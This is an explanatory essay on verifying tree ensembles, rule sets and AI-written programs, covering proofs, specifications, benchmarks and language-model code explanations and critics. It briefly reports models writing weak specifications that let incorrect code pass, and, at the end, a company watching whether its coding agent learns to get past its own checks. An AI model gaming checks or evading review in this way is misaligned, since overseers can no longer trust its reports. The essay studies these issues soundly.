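More recent methods handle larger ensembles. *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (2026) cites one that scales to 800 trees when checking how sensitive a model is to its inputs. That figure is a useful guide to what solvers can do, but an ensemble of 800 trees isn't necessarily harder to check than one of 300.

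### Training ensembles to be easy to check

Developers can also restrict a model to make it easier for a solver to check. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2023) lets two trees test the same input only if their thresholds differ by more than 2k, where k is the most an attacker can change an input.

Suppose one tree tests whether income is at least 40,000, another tests whether it is at least 45,000, and an applicant can misstate it by up to 2,000. The thresholds are 5,000 apart, so no single misstatement can cross both. A program can therefore find, for each tree separately, the smallest misstatement that makes it misclassify the applicant, and then combine the results. The time this takes grows only slightly faster than the size of the ensemble.

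On a restricted ensemble of 101 trees of depth six, the method checked all the test images of 2s and 6s in 129 seconds. With a limit of one minute per image, an established checker, SILVA, took 14,448 seconds on an ordinary forest of the same size and failed on 190 images. It still failed on 166 with a limit of ten minutes. The restricted ensemble was 99% accurate, the same as the ordinary forest. On malware data, however, the restriction lowered accuracy from 98% to as low as 88%.

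*Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to boosted trees and reports a loss of at most three percentage points. In the hardest test on clothing images, checking 500 cases took 4 seconds, compared with 3,448 seconds for SILVA on an ordinary ensemble of the same size. On the digits, SILVA was just as fast or faster.

The problem is still NP-hard for boosted trees if the attacker is limited in how much they can change the inputs in total. When every tree has one vote, the attacker should fool the trees that require the smallest changes. But boosted trees add different amounts to the score, so the attacker has to find the combination of trees that affects the score most within the limit, as in the knapsack problem.

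Both methods prove that small changes can't affect the model's decisions on particular test cases. They don't make it easier to prove that a behaviour never happens on any input, which the 2023 paper leaves to future work.

### Finding faults in rule sets

A solver can find some faults in a rule set without knowing what the rules are for. Consider these three:

1. if savings are under 10,000, refuse
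2. if income is at least 30,000 and savings are at least 10,000, approve
3. if income is at least 40,000, refuse

| Fault | What the solver looks for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction, if the rules have no order | An applicant who matches rules 2 and 3 | Income 45,000, savings 15,000 |
| Gap | An applicant who matches no rule | Income 25,000, savings 15,000 |
| Unreachable rule, if the first match decides | An applicant who matches rule 3 but not rule 1 or 2 | None exists, so rule 3 never applies |

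Rules 1 and 2 together make rule 3 unreachable, though neither does alone. Anyone with an income of at least 40,000 matches rule 1 if their savings are under 10,000 and rule 2 otherwise. A reader who compares the rules in pairs could miss this, especially if the rules are pages apart.

A computer can easily find contradictions when each condition compares one input with a threshold. Each rule then covers a box of possible inputs, and the computer only has to check whether each pair of boxes overlaps. A set of 500 rules has 124,750 pairs. Gaps and unreachable rules can be much harder to find because they may depend on many rules at once. To find a gap, the computer must search for an input that matches no rule. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva use this search in their NP-completeness proof for decision lists.

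A rule set that adds up weights, like those of Kumar and colleagues, is closer to a tree ensemble. Each rule acts as a small tree that outputs the rule's weight when the rule matches and zero otherwise, so the same solvers can check the rule set if its conditions are simple thresholds.

Once the solver finds a contradiction, a person still has to decide which rule is wrong. In the example, the lender may have meant rule 3 to say "under 40,000".

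### Trees that control games

When a tree plays a game or controls a robot, its actions affect the inputs it receives next. To prove that the tree never fails, a solver needs a model of the game or the physical world as well as the tree itself.

*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, which trains a decision tree to imitate a neural network that plays a game. The tree plays the game, and VIPER records the action the network would have taken in each situation. VIPER then trains a new tree on all the situations recorded so far, giving more weight to those where a wrong action would lower the score more. It repeats this several times and keeps the best tree.

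For the video game Pong, VIPER produced a tree with 769 nodes that played perfectly in tests. For each of five game positions, the researchers calculated how far the inputs could change before the tree chose a different action, which took under three seconds per position. They couldn't prove that the tree would never lose, because they had no precise model of how the game worked.

They did have such a model for a simplified version of Pong, where the tree had only 31 nodes. The solver found a situation in which this tree, which had also played perfectly in tests, would miss the ball.

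A tree with 769 nodes has 385 leaves, 35 times as many as the largest tree in Piltaver's experiments with readers. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that people can't work through VIPER's deep trees by hand. The trees may be larger than necessary, since *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that they don't achieve the best trade-off between size and performance. The solver's checks apply only to the trees and don't guarantee anything about the neural networks they imitate.

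### Which properties can a lender check?

A lender has to state exactly what must never happen. The solver then searches for a counterexample, and if none exists, the property holds. Here are four such questions about trees A and B:

| Property | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Bound on the output | Can anyone score above 4? | No |
| Robustness | If an applicant has an income of 55,000 and savings of 5,000, can changing each by up to 1,000 reverse the decision? | No |
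| Monotonicity | Can a higher income turn an approval into a refusal? | Yes, if it rises from 25,000 to 35,000 and savings are 15,000 |
| Equal treatment of matching applicants | Can two applicants who differ only in sex get different decisions? | No, because neither tree asks about sex |

A lender would want to know about this monotonicity fault. The applicant's score falls from 3 to 0 because the higher income moves them from B3 to B2. Someone reading tree B could see the drop, but would also have to check whether tree A offsets it. With hundreds of trees, that check would be infeasible without a solver.

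The lender may also have to exclude impossible applicants, such as a 19-year-old who has worked for 30 years, because the solver may otherwise report one as a counterexample. Kantchelian and colleagues show how to add some constraints of this kind, such as requiring exactly one of several yes/no inputs to be true.

The last property in the table covers only a small part of fairness. If women in the area have lower savings on average, the lender may refuse more women than men even if the trees don't use sex as an input. Whether this happens depends on how many men and women fall into each box, and the trees don't contain that information. The lender could add data about its applicants, but it would still have to decide which differences between people should be allowed to affect a loan, because a solver can't determine that.

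Most verification tools give either a proof or one counterexample, as *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* (2025) notes. One pair of applicants treated unequally could be a rare exception or part of a problem that affects thousands. That paper and *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (2026) therefore aim to measure the extent of a problem.

Some requirements can't be stated in terms of the model's inputs and outputs. For example, "Never refuse anyone who would have repaid" depends on what happens after the decision. The lender can test the model on past applicants, but no solver can prove that it will meet this requirement for future ones.

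### What a proof leaves unexplained

A solver might prove that nobody with an income under 50,000 and savings under 10,000 gets a loan, but the proof wouldn't show why 10,000 is important in the model, or whether it should be. The proof may also consist of millions of combinations that the solver ruled out, which is no easier to read than the ensemble.

Solvers can give partial explanations of individual decisions. Chen and colleagues let one input take any value while holding the others fixed, and check whether the decision can change. On images of digits, this identifies pixels that can't change the decision on their own. But two such pixels might still change it together, and the result doesn't show why the model uses the other pixels.

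A proof of one property is also weak evidence about others. Kantchelian and colleagues trained their hardened ensemble to withstand large changes to a few pixels, and it did so better than any other model they tested. But it was more sensitive than the original ensemble to small changes across many pixels.

A reader can sometimes notice a fault without knowing what to look for. In Lipton's pneumonia example, a doctor reading the model might be surprised that asthma lowers a patient's predicted risk. A solver could find the same pattern in an ensemble of hundreds of trees, but only if someone thought to ask about asthma.

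## When can proof replace the reading of a generated program?

A solver can check a tree by working through its leaves, but an ordinary program has loops and memory and may pass through an unlimited number of states. Experts used to spend years proving facts about such programs. Language models can now write many of these proofs, and a computer can check them without anyone reading them. Someone still has to read the specification, which states precisely what the program must do. For a long sorting routine, this is much less work than reading the code, but if a specification is as long as the code, it saves no work.

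### Specifying a sort

A specification has a precondition, which limits the inputs the program must handle, and a postcondition, which describes an acceptable output. For a program that sorts whole numbers, the obvious postcondition is that the output is in order. But a program can meet this by returning an empty list every time. Useless programs can meet some stronger versions too:

| Postcondition | What a useless program could return for 3, 1, 1 |
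|---|---|
| The output is in order | an empty list |
| It is also as long as the input | 0, 0, 0 |
| It also contains only numbers from the input | 3, 3, 3 |
| It also contains each number as often as the input does | nothing, because only 1, 1, 3 qualifies |

The last version requires the output to be a rearrangement of the input, and only one output satisfies it for each input. But it doesn't limit the running time, so a program could try every ordering until it found the right one. A list of 20 different numbers has about 2.4 quintillion orderings.

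A precondition can also be wrong. If it requires the list to have fewer than zero items, every program meets the specification, because no input can make it fail.

### How a proof covers every input

This program takes each item in turn and moves it left until it is in the right place:

```
def sort_list(a):
    for i in range(len(a)):
        j = i
        while j > 0 and a[j-1] > a[j]:
            a[j-1], a[j] = a[j], a[j-1]
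            j = j - 1
    return a
```

However many lists a tester tries, others remain. A proof can cover them all by using a loop invariant, a statement that is true at the start of every round of a loop. For the outer loop, the invariant is that the first i items are in order and the whole list is a rearrangement of the input. The proof goes as follows:

1. At the start, i is 0 and nothing has moved, so the invariant is true.
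2. Suppose it is true at the start of some round. The inner loop only swaps neighbours, so the list remains a rearrangement of the input. It moves the next item left past every larger one, so the first i + 1 items are now in order.
3. After the last round, the ordered part is the whole list, which gives the postcondition.
4. The program always stops, because j falls by one with each swap and can't go below zero, and the outer loop has a fixed number of rounds.

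A complete proof would also need an invariant for the inner loop.

Proof assistants such as Lean, Rocq and Isabelle pass every step of a proof to a kernel, a small program that accepts only steps allowed by fixed logical rules. If the kernel is correct, it rejects any supposed proof of a false statement, so users don't have to trust the person or language model that wrote the proof.

Dafny and Verus, two languages designed for verification, rely on a solver instead. The programmer supplies hints such as loop invariants, and the solver tries to complete the proof. This is often less work, but users have to trust a much larger program. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) also points out that solver-based proofs can be brittle and hard to debug.

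An author can leave gaps in a proof in either kind of system. In Lean, `sorry` stands for a missing proof, and in Dafny, `assume(false)` lets the solver prove anything that follows it. A simple program can search for these gaps, so nobody has to read the proof to find them.

### What proof used to cost

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls what other programs can do. According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it, seL4 had 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly code, and the proof covered 7,500 lines of the C. The proof itself took 200,000 lines, or about 27 for every line it covered. The whole project, including design and new tools, took about 25 person-years. Lin (2026), in *Paper Notes*, puts the share spent on proving seL4 itself at about 11.

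By comparison, one careful reading of 7,500 lines at 150 lines an hour would take 50 hours. But proof can be far more thorough. The seL4 project's website quotes researchers who tested C compilers with randomly generated programs. In 2011, the development version of CompCert, a compiler with a correctness proof, was the only one in which they couldn't find wrongly translated code, even though they used about six years of processor time.

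The proof described in *seL4* assumes that the compiler, assembly code, boot code and hardware are correct. It doesn't cover a bit flipped by a cosmic ray, as in Creel's balloon telescopes. The specification is also long, at about 4,900 lines, and Trustworthy Systems acknowledges that people can include something they don't mean or leave out something they do. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026) notes that changes to the kernel require new proofs.

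### How well language models write verified code

In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave nine language models formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs. They call this "vericoding", in contrast to "vibe coding", which starts from an informal description. Each programming language had more than 2,000 tasks, and models usually had five attempts at each task.

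| Language | Best single model | Solved by at least one model |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% | 82.2% |
| Verus | 30.9% | 44.3% |
| Lean | 17.9% | 26.8% |

Bursuc and colleagues suggest that Lean had the lowest success rate because models had mostly learned to use it for mathematics. Most of the tasks needed fewer than 100 lines. Models failed more often when their solutions were longer, while the length of the specification made less difference.

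Ye and colleagues tested the stages separately on 189 Lean problems. OpenAI's o3, the best general-purpose model they tested, wrote correct code for 72.6% of the problems, a sound and complete specification for 52.3%, and a successful proof for 4.9%.

Figures from 2025 on how often models can prove their programs correct are now badly out of date. In the benchmark *CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a model reads an English description of a small program, writes a specification, and proves it equivalent to a reference specification written by a person. It then writes the program and proves it correct. The best systems originally completed one of the 161 problems. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 completed 59, although the earlier systems had different tools and only ten minutes per problem.

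Most of the remaining failures came from flaws in the benchmark. Sosso and colleagues found arguable errors in 80 of the reference specifications, and the benchmark's creators accepted all the findings. Claude succeeded on 151 of the 157 feasible problems when any reasonable reading of the English counted. The agents judged which readings were reasonable, though the researchers inspected Claude's results. One of the infeasible problems depends on the same unsolved question as the three-line halving-and-tripling program.

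Newer models also do well on proofs from larger software projects. In *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026), Claude Opus 5 solved 99 of 100 Lean tasks at low effort and all 100 at the highest setting tested. The researchers ran only these 100 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. Results still depend on the tools. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026) reports a 31.4% success rate with VeriFast, a verifier for languages such as C.

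Agents have also verified whole systems:

- *Trustworthy Software Project Generation* (2026) describes an interpreter for 47 processor instructions. In 30 minutes, an agent wrote 1,859 lines of Rocq for its core, with proofs, and Rocq turned them into 2,848 lines of C++. A matching attempt in Dafny didn't finish in that time.
- *CompCert4Lean* (2026) moved the CompCert compiler from Rocq to Lean in six weeks, with proofs of all 4,908 recorded obligations. The first version of CompCert had taken people about three person-years. However, the agents started with its definitions and theorems, so the comparison overstates how much faster they were.
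- *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) covers xv6, a small operating system used for teaching. The work runs to 1.6 million lines of Rocq.

Nobody has to read all 1.6 million lines, which would take more than 10,000 hours at 150 lines an hour. Most of the lines are proofs, which Rocq checks. The agents also wrote a specification for each function, and if the specifications conflict, the final proof fails. A reader can therefore concentrate on the top-level theorem and every definition it uses. The definitions need reading because a theorem that the kernel never enters an "unsafe state" is worth little if the definition of that term leaves out the states people care about.

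### Can people tell whether a specification is right?

In the paper *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods, to judge specifications written in signal temporal logic, which describes how quantities may change over time. Each specification constrained the movements of a robot team in a game of capture the flag. Participants had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win, whether some such plan could lose, or whether no plan could meet it.

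Participants were right 45% of the time on average. Half of the specifications were valid, so always answering "valid" would have scored about 50%. Participants leaned towards that answer, and were usually right about valid specifications and usually wrong about those that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan and stopped, instead of considering every plan the specification allowed.

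Participants familiar with formal methods did somewhat better, but they were just as confident when wrong as when right. Translating the symbols into English or drawing a decision tree made no significant difference. Complexity made no significant difference either, though the specifications had only 17 to 49 symbols. Siu and colleagues also reviewed 25 papers that claimed people could interpret such specifications, and none had tested the claim on anyone but its own authors.

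The experiment is a harsh test because most participants had only just learned the notation and the game. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied people who had already encountered linear temporal logic, a simpler language with words such as "always", "eventually" and "until". These participants translated short formulas into English and English sentences into formulas.

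| Task | Students, 2021 | Researchers | Students, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong when reading a formula | 23% | 15% | 24% |
| Wrong when writing a formula | 47% | 28% | 47% |

Many students misunderstood "until". In this logic, "the account stays frozen until the debt is repaid" requires the debt to be repaid eventually, whereas in everyday English it can be true even if the customer never repays. The most common mistake in writing formulas was leaving out "always". Without it, a rule that refuses anyone with a past default covers only the first moment, not later applications.

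People made fewer mistakes reading specifications than writing them, which is encouraging if people are to review specifications written by language models. But suppose a specification has ten formulas, and a researcher has an independent 15% chance of misreading each one. The chance of reading all ten correctly is 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%.

### Weak specifications from language models

A language model can prove that its program meets a specification it wrote, even when that specification omits something important. In one case from *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), a model had to specify pairs of numbers with no common factor above 1. It required only that the two numbers weren't both even, which allows the pair 3 and 6. In another, the specification required a rectangle with valid side lengths but didn't require the best one.

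A proof can also leave out running time. *AxDafny* (2026) reports that a system produced verified programs for 52 of 100 medium-difficulty programming problems. After translation into Python, only six of the 52 passed the original tests, and the other 46 ran out of time or memory. The proofs didn't cover speed, though the translation may have slowed the programs down.

A model may write a worse specification if it is shown the code. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) examined specifications that let incorrect programs pass and found that in most cases the incorrect code had misled the model, so the specification described what the program did rather than what it should have done. For GPT-5.5, this happened in 82% of such cases. A developer can reduce the risk by having a model write the specification from the requirements alone, before any code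 exists.

People make similar mistakes. Fifteen of the faulty CLEVER references used "and" where they needed "if … then". Suppose a lender means "if the applicant has a past default and no collateral, then the program refuses". The faulty version is "the applicant has a past default and no collateral, and the program refuses". That statement is false for any applicant with collateral, whatever the program does, so no program can satisfy it.

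Comparing a specification with a second one can fail to reveal that no program can satisfy it. CLEVER counts two specifications as equivalent if exactly the same programs satisfy them, so any two impossible specifications pass. Sosso and colleagues found two such cases. They also found that the proof stage exposed only about half of the faulty reference specifications. Claude proved programs correct against 34 of the faulty ones that this stage did not expose.

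Some checks can help find mistakes in a specification. *DafnyCert* (2026) calls a specification strong if it allows at most one output for each input, and produces evidence of strength or weakness that Dafny can check. The final version of the sorting specification would count as strong. But "sort from largest to smallest" is also strong, so strength doesn't show that a specification is the one people wanted. Weakness can be harmless, since a route planner may have several equally short routes to choose from. *claimcheck* (2026) instead has one language model translate a specification into English and another compare the translation with the original request. In one example, this revealed that a specification described removing the last item of a list when the request was to remove the first.

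### What checked proofs leave to mathematicians

In mathematics, checking proofs by computer can save a lot of reading, because a theorem with a long proof may take one line to state. In August 2026, OpenAI released solutions to ten problems that had been open for at least ten years. Quartz (2026) describes a 249-page manuscript and Lean proofs with no missing steps. Someone who only wants to know whether the theorems are true can run Lean instead of reading the proofs, but they still have to read the formal statements and their definitions to check that these match the original problems.

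Checking a proof in Lean can't show why a theorem matters, whether its main idea is new or who deserves credit. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* argues that it would be a misrepresentation to claim human authorship of a proof generated entirely by a machine. A mathematician who wants to use the method elsewhere also has to read and understand the argument.

In October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, many with Lean proofs. According to The Next Web, OpenAI warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors, so mathematicians have to check those arguments themselves. They can start with the statements of the formally proved results, but there are still hundreds of statements to read.

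### Proofs about the physical world

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argue in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023) that people could use programs written by an AI system far more capable than themselves, without trusting the system or understanding its work, as long as each program came with a proof that it met their specification. This would be possible because checking a proof is mechanical, even if finding it takes superhuman ability.

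*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (David Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) describes how to extend this to systems that act in the world. It proposes three components: a mathematical model of how the system affects its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification within that model. The guarantee can also be a limit on the probability of harm.

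The main objection, made by Andrew Dickson on LessWrong in 2024, is that a proof about a model applies to the world only as far as the model is accurate. To prove that a delivery drone will never hit anyone, for example, an engineer needs a model of the wind, the motors and the people below. Nobody can list everything a person might do, and a mistake in the model can make a valid proof misleading.

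The model doesn't have to predict exactly what will happen. It can allow for any wind up to 100 km/h and any walking speed a person could reach, and the proof then covers every combination. This works well for uncertainties that engineers can identify and measure. But no proof can show that the wind will stay below 100 km/h, and if the model allows for too much, the proof may fail for every useful drone.

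The case for proof is therefore much stronger for compilers and operating systems, where the important events happen inside a computer. seL4's proof still assumes that the hardware works, but engineers can test that assumption more easily than they can test a model of a city street. The lack of a precise model also limited what researchers could prove about VIPER's Pong controllers.

### When to rely on the proof

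A proof can take over from reading if the specification meets three conditions:

- It is much shorter than the program, including all the definitions a reader needs.
- It covers everything that matters for the purpose.
- The people relying on it understand it, preferably after testing themselves on examples it should accept and reject.

| Program and claim | Much shorter? | Complete for the purpose? | Understandable? |
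|---|---|---|---|
| A long, fast sorting routine returns the right list | yes | yes, apart from speed | yes |
| A one-line program removes an item from a list | no | yes | yes |
| A 1,000-line lending program never approves an applicant with a past default and no collateral | yes | yes, for this prohibition | yes |
| The lending program approves everyone who will repay | yes | no, because repayment depends on later events | yes |
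| A program recognises dogs in photographs | nobody knows how to write the specification | – | – |

The second row comes from Ye and colleagues. Their specification for removing an item has four conditions, including the precondition, while the program is a single call to a library function. Across their benchmark, the median program has nine lines and the median specification has four, but the longest specification (62 lines) is longer than the longest program (38 lines). For programs this small, reading the code may be just as easy as reading the specification.

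Proof can save more reading in larger programs, especially if one statement covers many functions. *Intent Formalization* (2026) argues that a well-chosen invariant for a whole module can replace hundreds of specifications for individual functions. For a module that handles bank accounts, the invariant might be that the balances always add up to all deposits minus all withdrawals. A reviewer can understand that without knowing how each function moves the money.

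A lender can benefit from proof without a complete specification. If it proves that the program obeys the prohibition in the third row, it can stop searching the code for violations. But a program that refuses every applicant would also obey the prohibition, so someone still has to check whether the other decisions make sense.

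## Can a language model's explanation of the code stand in for reading it?

If nobody has time to read all 1,000 lines of the lending program to check what a proof leaves open, the lender could ask a language model to explain the program in a page of plain English. But if the lender relies on that explanation alone, it has to trust an opaque model, which is what it chose a program to avoid.

The lender keeps some of the benefits of using a program, although it now relies on the language model to understand the program's decisions. The program still makes those decisions and runs the same way every time, and anyone who doubts part of the explanation can check the code.

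### Explanations and certificates

A language model might claim that the lending program approves a particular existing customer who has a past default and no collateral. The lender can check this by entering that customer's details and running the program. If the program approves the customer, the lender has found a fault, even if the language model is unreliable.

Suppose the model's explanation is that the program never approves anyone with a past default and no collateral. Tests can't confirm this, so the lender has to trust the explanation, read the code or get a proof.

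A certificate is evidence that people can check without trusting whoever produced it. Failing tests and machine-checked proofs are both certificates. A failing test shows how a program behaves on a particular input, and a proof can show that it never behaves in a given way. An ordinary explanation provides no such evidence. Even with a failing test, someone still has to decide whether the behaviour is wrong.

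### Rebuilding a program from its explanation

One way to test an explanation is to see whether it contains enough information to rebuild the program. Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2023), in *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models*, turned this idea into a readability score called LINT. They used separate sessions of GPT-4 for each role:

1. An explainer receives the program and a description of its programming language. It writes a plain-English explanation without jargon or line-by-line instructions.
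2. A verifier looks for programming jargon. If it finds any, the explainer has to write a new explanation.
3. A reconstructor receives the explanation and the language description, but not the program, and writes five programs.
4. The researchers compare each rebuilt program's behaviour with the original's on a scale from 0 to 1, and keep the best result.

The LINT score of a set of programs is the average of these best results. Without the ban on line-by-line instructions, the explainer could dictate the code, and even a neural network would score well because the explanation could list its weights.

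For ten standard tasks, such as calculating a square root, GPT-4 rebuilt every ordinary C program correctly, for a score of 1. Programs that did the same tasks but had won a contest for unreadable C code all scored 0.

They then tested programs that play MicroRTS, a strategy game, and made them harder to read by adding lines that had no effect. The table shows how often the rebuilt program chose the same action as the original.

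| Programs | Original | Some useless lines | More useless lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 written by a learning algorithm | 0.945 | 0.866 | 0.732 |
| 10 written by people | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.85 |

With 23 useless lines added to the program, the explanations scored 0.732, which made them no more help than a random guess at the strategy. Another program picked at random from the learning algorithm's output matched the original 0.733 of the time, mostly because so many actions in the game are routine.

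### Readable to people or to models?

LINT clearly responds to changes that should make code harder to read, but no people took part in the tests. Bashir and colleagues acknowledge that studies with users remain the gold standard. They add that a language model may have more information about a game than a beginner does, or may lack information about an unusual programming language that the people who use it understand well.

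The test is also easier than reading because it keeps the best of five attempts. If an explanation is so vague that the reconstructor gets the program right only one time in three, there is still an 87% chance that at least one attempt earns a perfect score. A person who reads the explanation may form only one interpretation of the program.

One of the paper's examples shows how a misleading explanation can score well. The program has units attack any enemy in range, but according to the explanation they "remain idle" as a guard. The reconstructor still wrote the correct attack instruction, perhaps because it also had the description of the game's language. A person with only the explanation would probably have got this wrong.

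The explanation also left out that training workers takes priority over everything else. The rebuilt program lacked this priority but behaved identically, because the player can't afford anything else early in the game. A high score therefore shows that two programs agree in the situations tested, which isn't enough to rule out a behaviour.

LINT is best understood as measuring how readable a program is to a particular language model. If a newer model could rebuild the contest entries, their LINT scores would rise, but people would find the code just as baffling.

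### How often are explanations wrong?

In *Identifying Inaccurate Descriptions in LLM-generated Code Comments via Test Execution*, Kang, Milliken and Yoo (2024) had three language models write comments for 180 Java functions and checked all 540 comments by hand. About a fifth of GPT-4's comments contained a false statement, as did a third of GPT-3's and at least half of the open model StarCoder's. According to one comment, a function raises an error if a certain input isn't positive, but the function actually returns a special value meaning "not a number". Other comments mentioned functions that didn't exist or were wrong about what another function did.

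Newer models are much better at explaining what code does. Khatib, Vasilescu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Mutation-Analysis to Examine an LLM's Ability to Summarize Code*, asked a model to explain a program, made a small change that altered the program's behaviour, and asked for a new explanation in a fresh session. They then checked whether a person could identify the change by comparing the two explanations. Across 150 changes to 50 programs written by people, a person could do this for 49.3% of GPT-4's explanations and 85.3% of GPT-5.2's.

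In one case, a function called `get_min` returned the first item of a heap, a data structure that keeps its smallest item first. When the researchers changed it to return the last item, GPT-4 still wrote that it returned the smallest. Programmers who read top-down can make the same mistake.

Explanations in this experiment could also fail by leaving something out. In another case, the researchers removed a value that a function was supposed to return, and neither explanation was detailed enough to mention it. A lender could miss a fault because of an omission or a false statement. If each of the lending program's 40 functions differed in one small way from what its name suggests, explanations with GPT-5.2's success rate would miss about six of the differences.

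Results may be worse for longer programs. On a separate set of programs, GPT-4's success rate fell from 76.5% for single functions to 17.3% for systems that run several tasks at once. Current models probably do better than GPT-4 on both, but they may still do worse as programs become more complex.

A lender could also ask a language model to rewrite confusing code more clearly, but the new version might behave differently. In *Can LLMs Recover Program Semantics?*, Feng and Saha (2025) trained three models to restore C programs that had been automatically obfuscated, for example by changing `a + 1` to `(a * 4 + 4) / 4`. On obfuscated arithmetic, the small model Ministral-8B scored 61 out of 100 for readability but only 30 for preserving the program's behaviour. GPT-4.1-mini scored 57 for readability and 95 for preserving behaviour.

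Even the 95 may be too high. Feng and Saha measured behaviour by comparing how many test cases an analysis tool generated for each program, so a function that adds 1 and a function that adds 2 could look identical. The models were also small, so the scores are weak evidence about today's best models. Still, the difference between the two scores shows that neat code is not evidence that a rewrite preserves the original program's behaviour.

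### Models that look for faults

A reviewer can ask a language model what is wrong with a program instead of what it does. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI trained to write such critiques. Contractors hid subtle bugs in code written by ChatGPT, then rated critiques by how well they exposed the bugs.

CriticGPT caught many more of the hidden bugs than human reviewers, who had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. But it also reported more bugs that didn't exist. When reviewers started from its critique and edited it, they caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did alone, with fewer false reports. The code was typically short, and the study didn't cover bugs spread across many parts of a program.

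OpenAI also ran CriticGPT on mostly non-code training data that a contractor had rated flawless. Where it flagged a problem, a contractor who saw the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the problem was serious. Without critiques, a second contractor gave similarly low ratings 6% of the time. Some of this difference may come from CriticGPT flagging the worst answers, and some from contractors being persuaded by wrong critiques.

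By late 2025, OpenAI was using a much more capable reviewer. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) explains that the reviewer can search a project's entire code and run it, which helped it catch more serious problems and raise fewer false alarms. The reviewer commented on 36% of the changes written entirely by OpenAI's coding agent, and 46% of those comments led the author to change the code, compared with 53% of its comments on changes written by people.

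These are the company's own figures, and an author can accept a comment that is wrong. Developers in open-source projects adopted far fewer of the agents' suggestions. Zhong and colleagues examined a sample of 383 suggestions that these developers had rejected, and the most common reason was that the suggested code was incorrect (28.7% of cases).

A reviewer that makes no comment may still have found something suspicious. Trębacz and colleagues want it to report a possible bug only if the expected benefit is positive:

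P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose catching a bug saves 60 minutes, checking a report takes 10, and a false alarm wastes another 15. If the reviewer estimates a 20% chance that a bug is real, the expected saving is 12 − 10 − 12 = −10 minutes, so it should not report the bug. That makes sense for busy developers, but a lender trying to rule out illegal loan refusals would want to know about a 20% chance of a fault. OpenAI warns its users not to treat a clean review as a guarantee.

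### Do explanations help people catch errors?

A useful explanation makes people more likely to accept correct answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. Many explanations seem to make people more likely to accept both. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) summarises experiments in which explanations increased reliance on AI whether or not it was right. *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025) cites the same effect for incorrect explanations. According to earlier research cited in *Adjust for Trust* (2025), people tend to believe long, plausible explanations without checking their accuracy or logic.

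The evidence on code review is thin. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026), 34 people decided whether to accept code changes, with different amounts of explanation for the AI's recommendation. The researchers found no clear effect on trust, and they didn't test whether explanations helped people reject bad recommendations, which a lender would need to know.

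*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. People judged the accuracy of a chatbot's claims about data, and some could follow links to the steps and results behind each claim. People with the links judged wrong claims to be less accurate than people with the code or no explanation did. In another experiment, people with links judged correct claims to be more accurate than people with no explanation did. The researchers think the steps and results were easier to take in than code.

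The experiments measured how accurate claims seemed, and the claims were about data rather than programs. But a lender could use the same idea by asking for an explanation that links each sentence to the relevant lines of code and to the values those lines produce for a real applicant.

It may also help to delay the explanation. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* cites evidence that people are less likely to rely on AI uncritically if they have to work on a problem before seeing the AI's answer, though this takes more effort. The apartment-price experiments of Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had a similar result.

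### Asking more models

Another model can catch a mistake only if it doesn't make the same one. Suppose two models each have a probability q of missing a fault, and their misses have a correlation of ρ. The probability that both miss it is

q² + ρ × q × (1 − q)

If two models each miss the fault 15% of the time, both miss it 2.3% of the time when their mistakes are independent, 8.6% when the correlation between their mistakes is 0.5, and 15%, the same as one model alone, when they always make the same mistakes.

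There is some reason to expect different models to make the same mistakes. Khatib and colleagues report that both GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had trouble distinguishing what a program did from what such programs usually do. A misleading name like `get_min` could fool any model that relies on familiar patterns. In *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026), a software student who consulted a second model recalled that it "kept giving similar answers". This is only one anecdote, and the answers may have been right, but the student had no way to tell.

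Having a model check its own output is riskier still. Kang and colleagues asked GPT-3 whether its own comments matched the code, and its answers had no statistically significant relationship with the comments' accuracy. Yet this kind of checking is common. In the projects that Zhong and colleagues studied, 94% of AI agents' reviews of code from agent accounts were reviews of the agent's own code. OpenAI's reviewer and coding agent also share an underlying model, and the company watches for signs that the agent is learning to get past its own checks.

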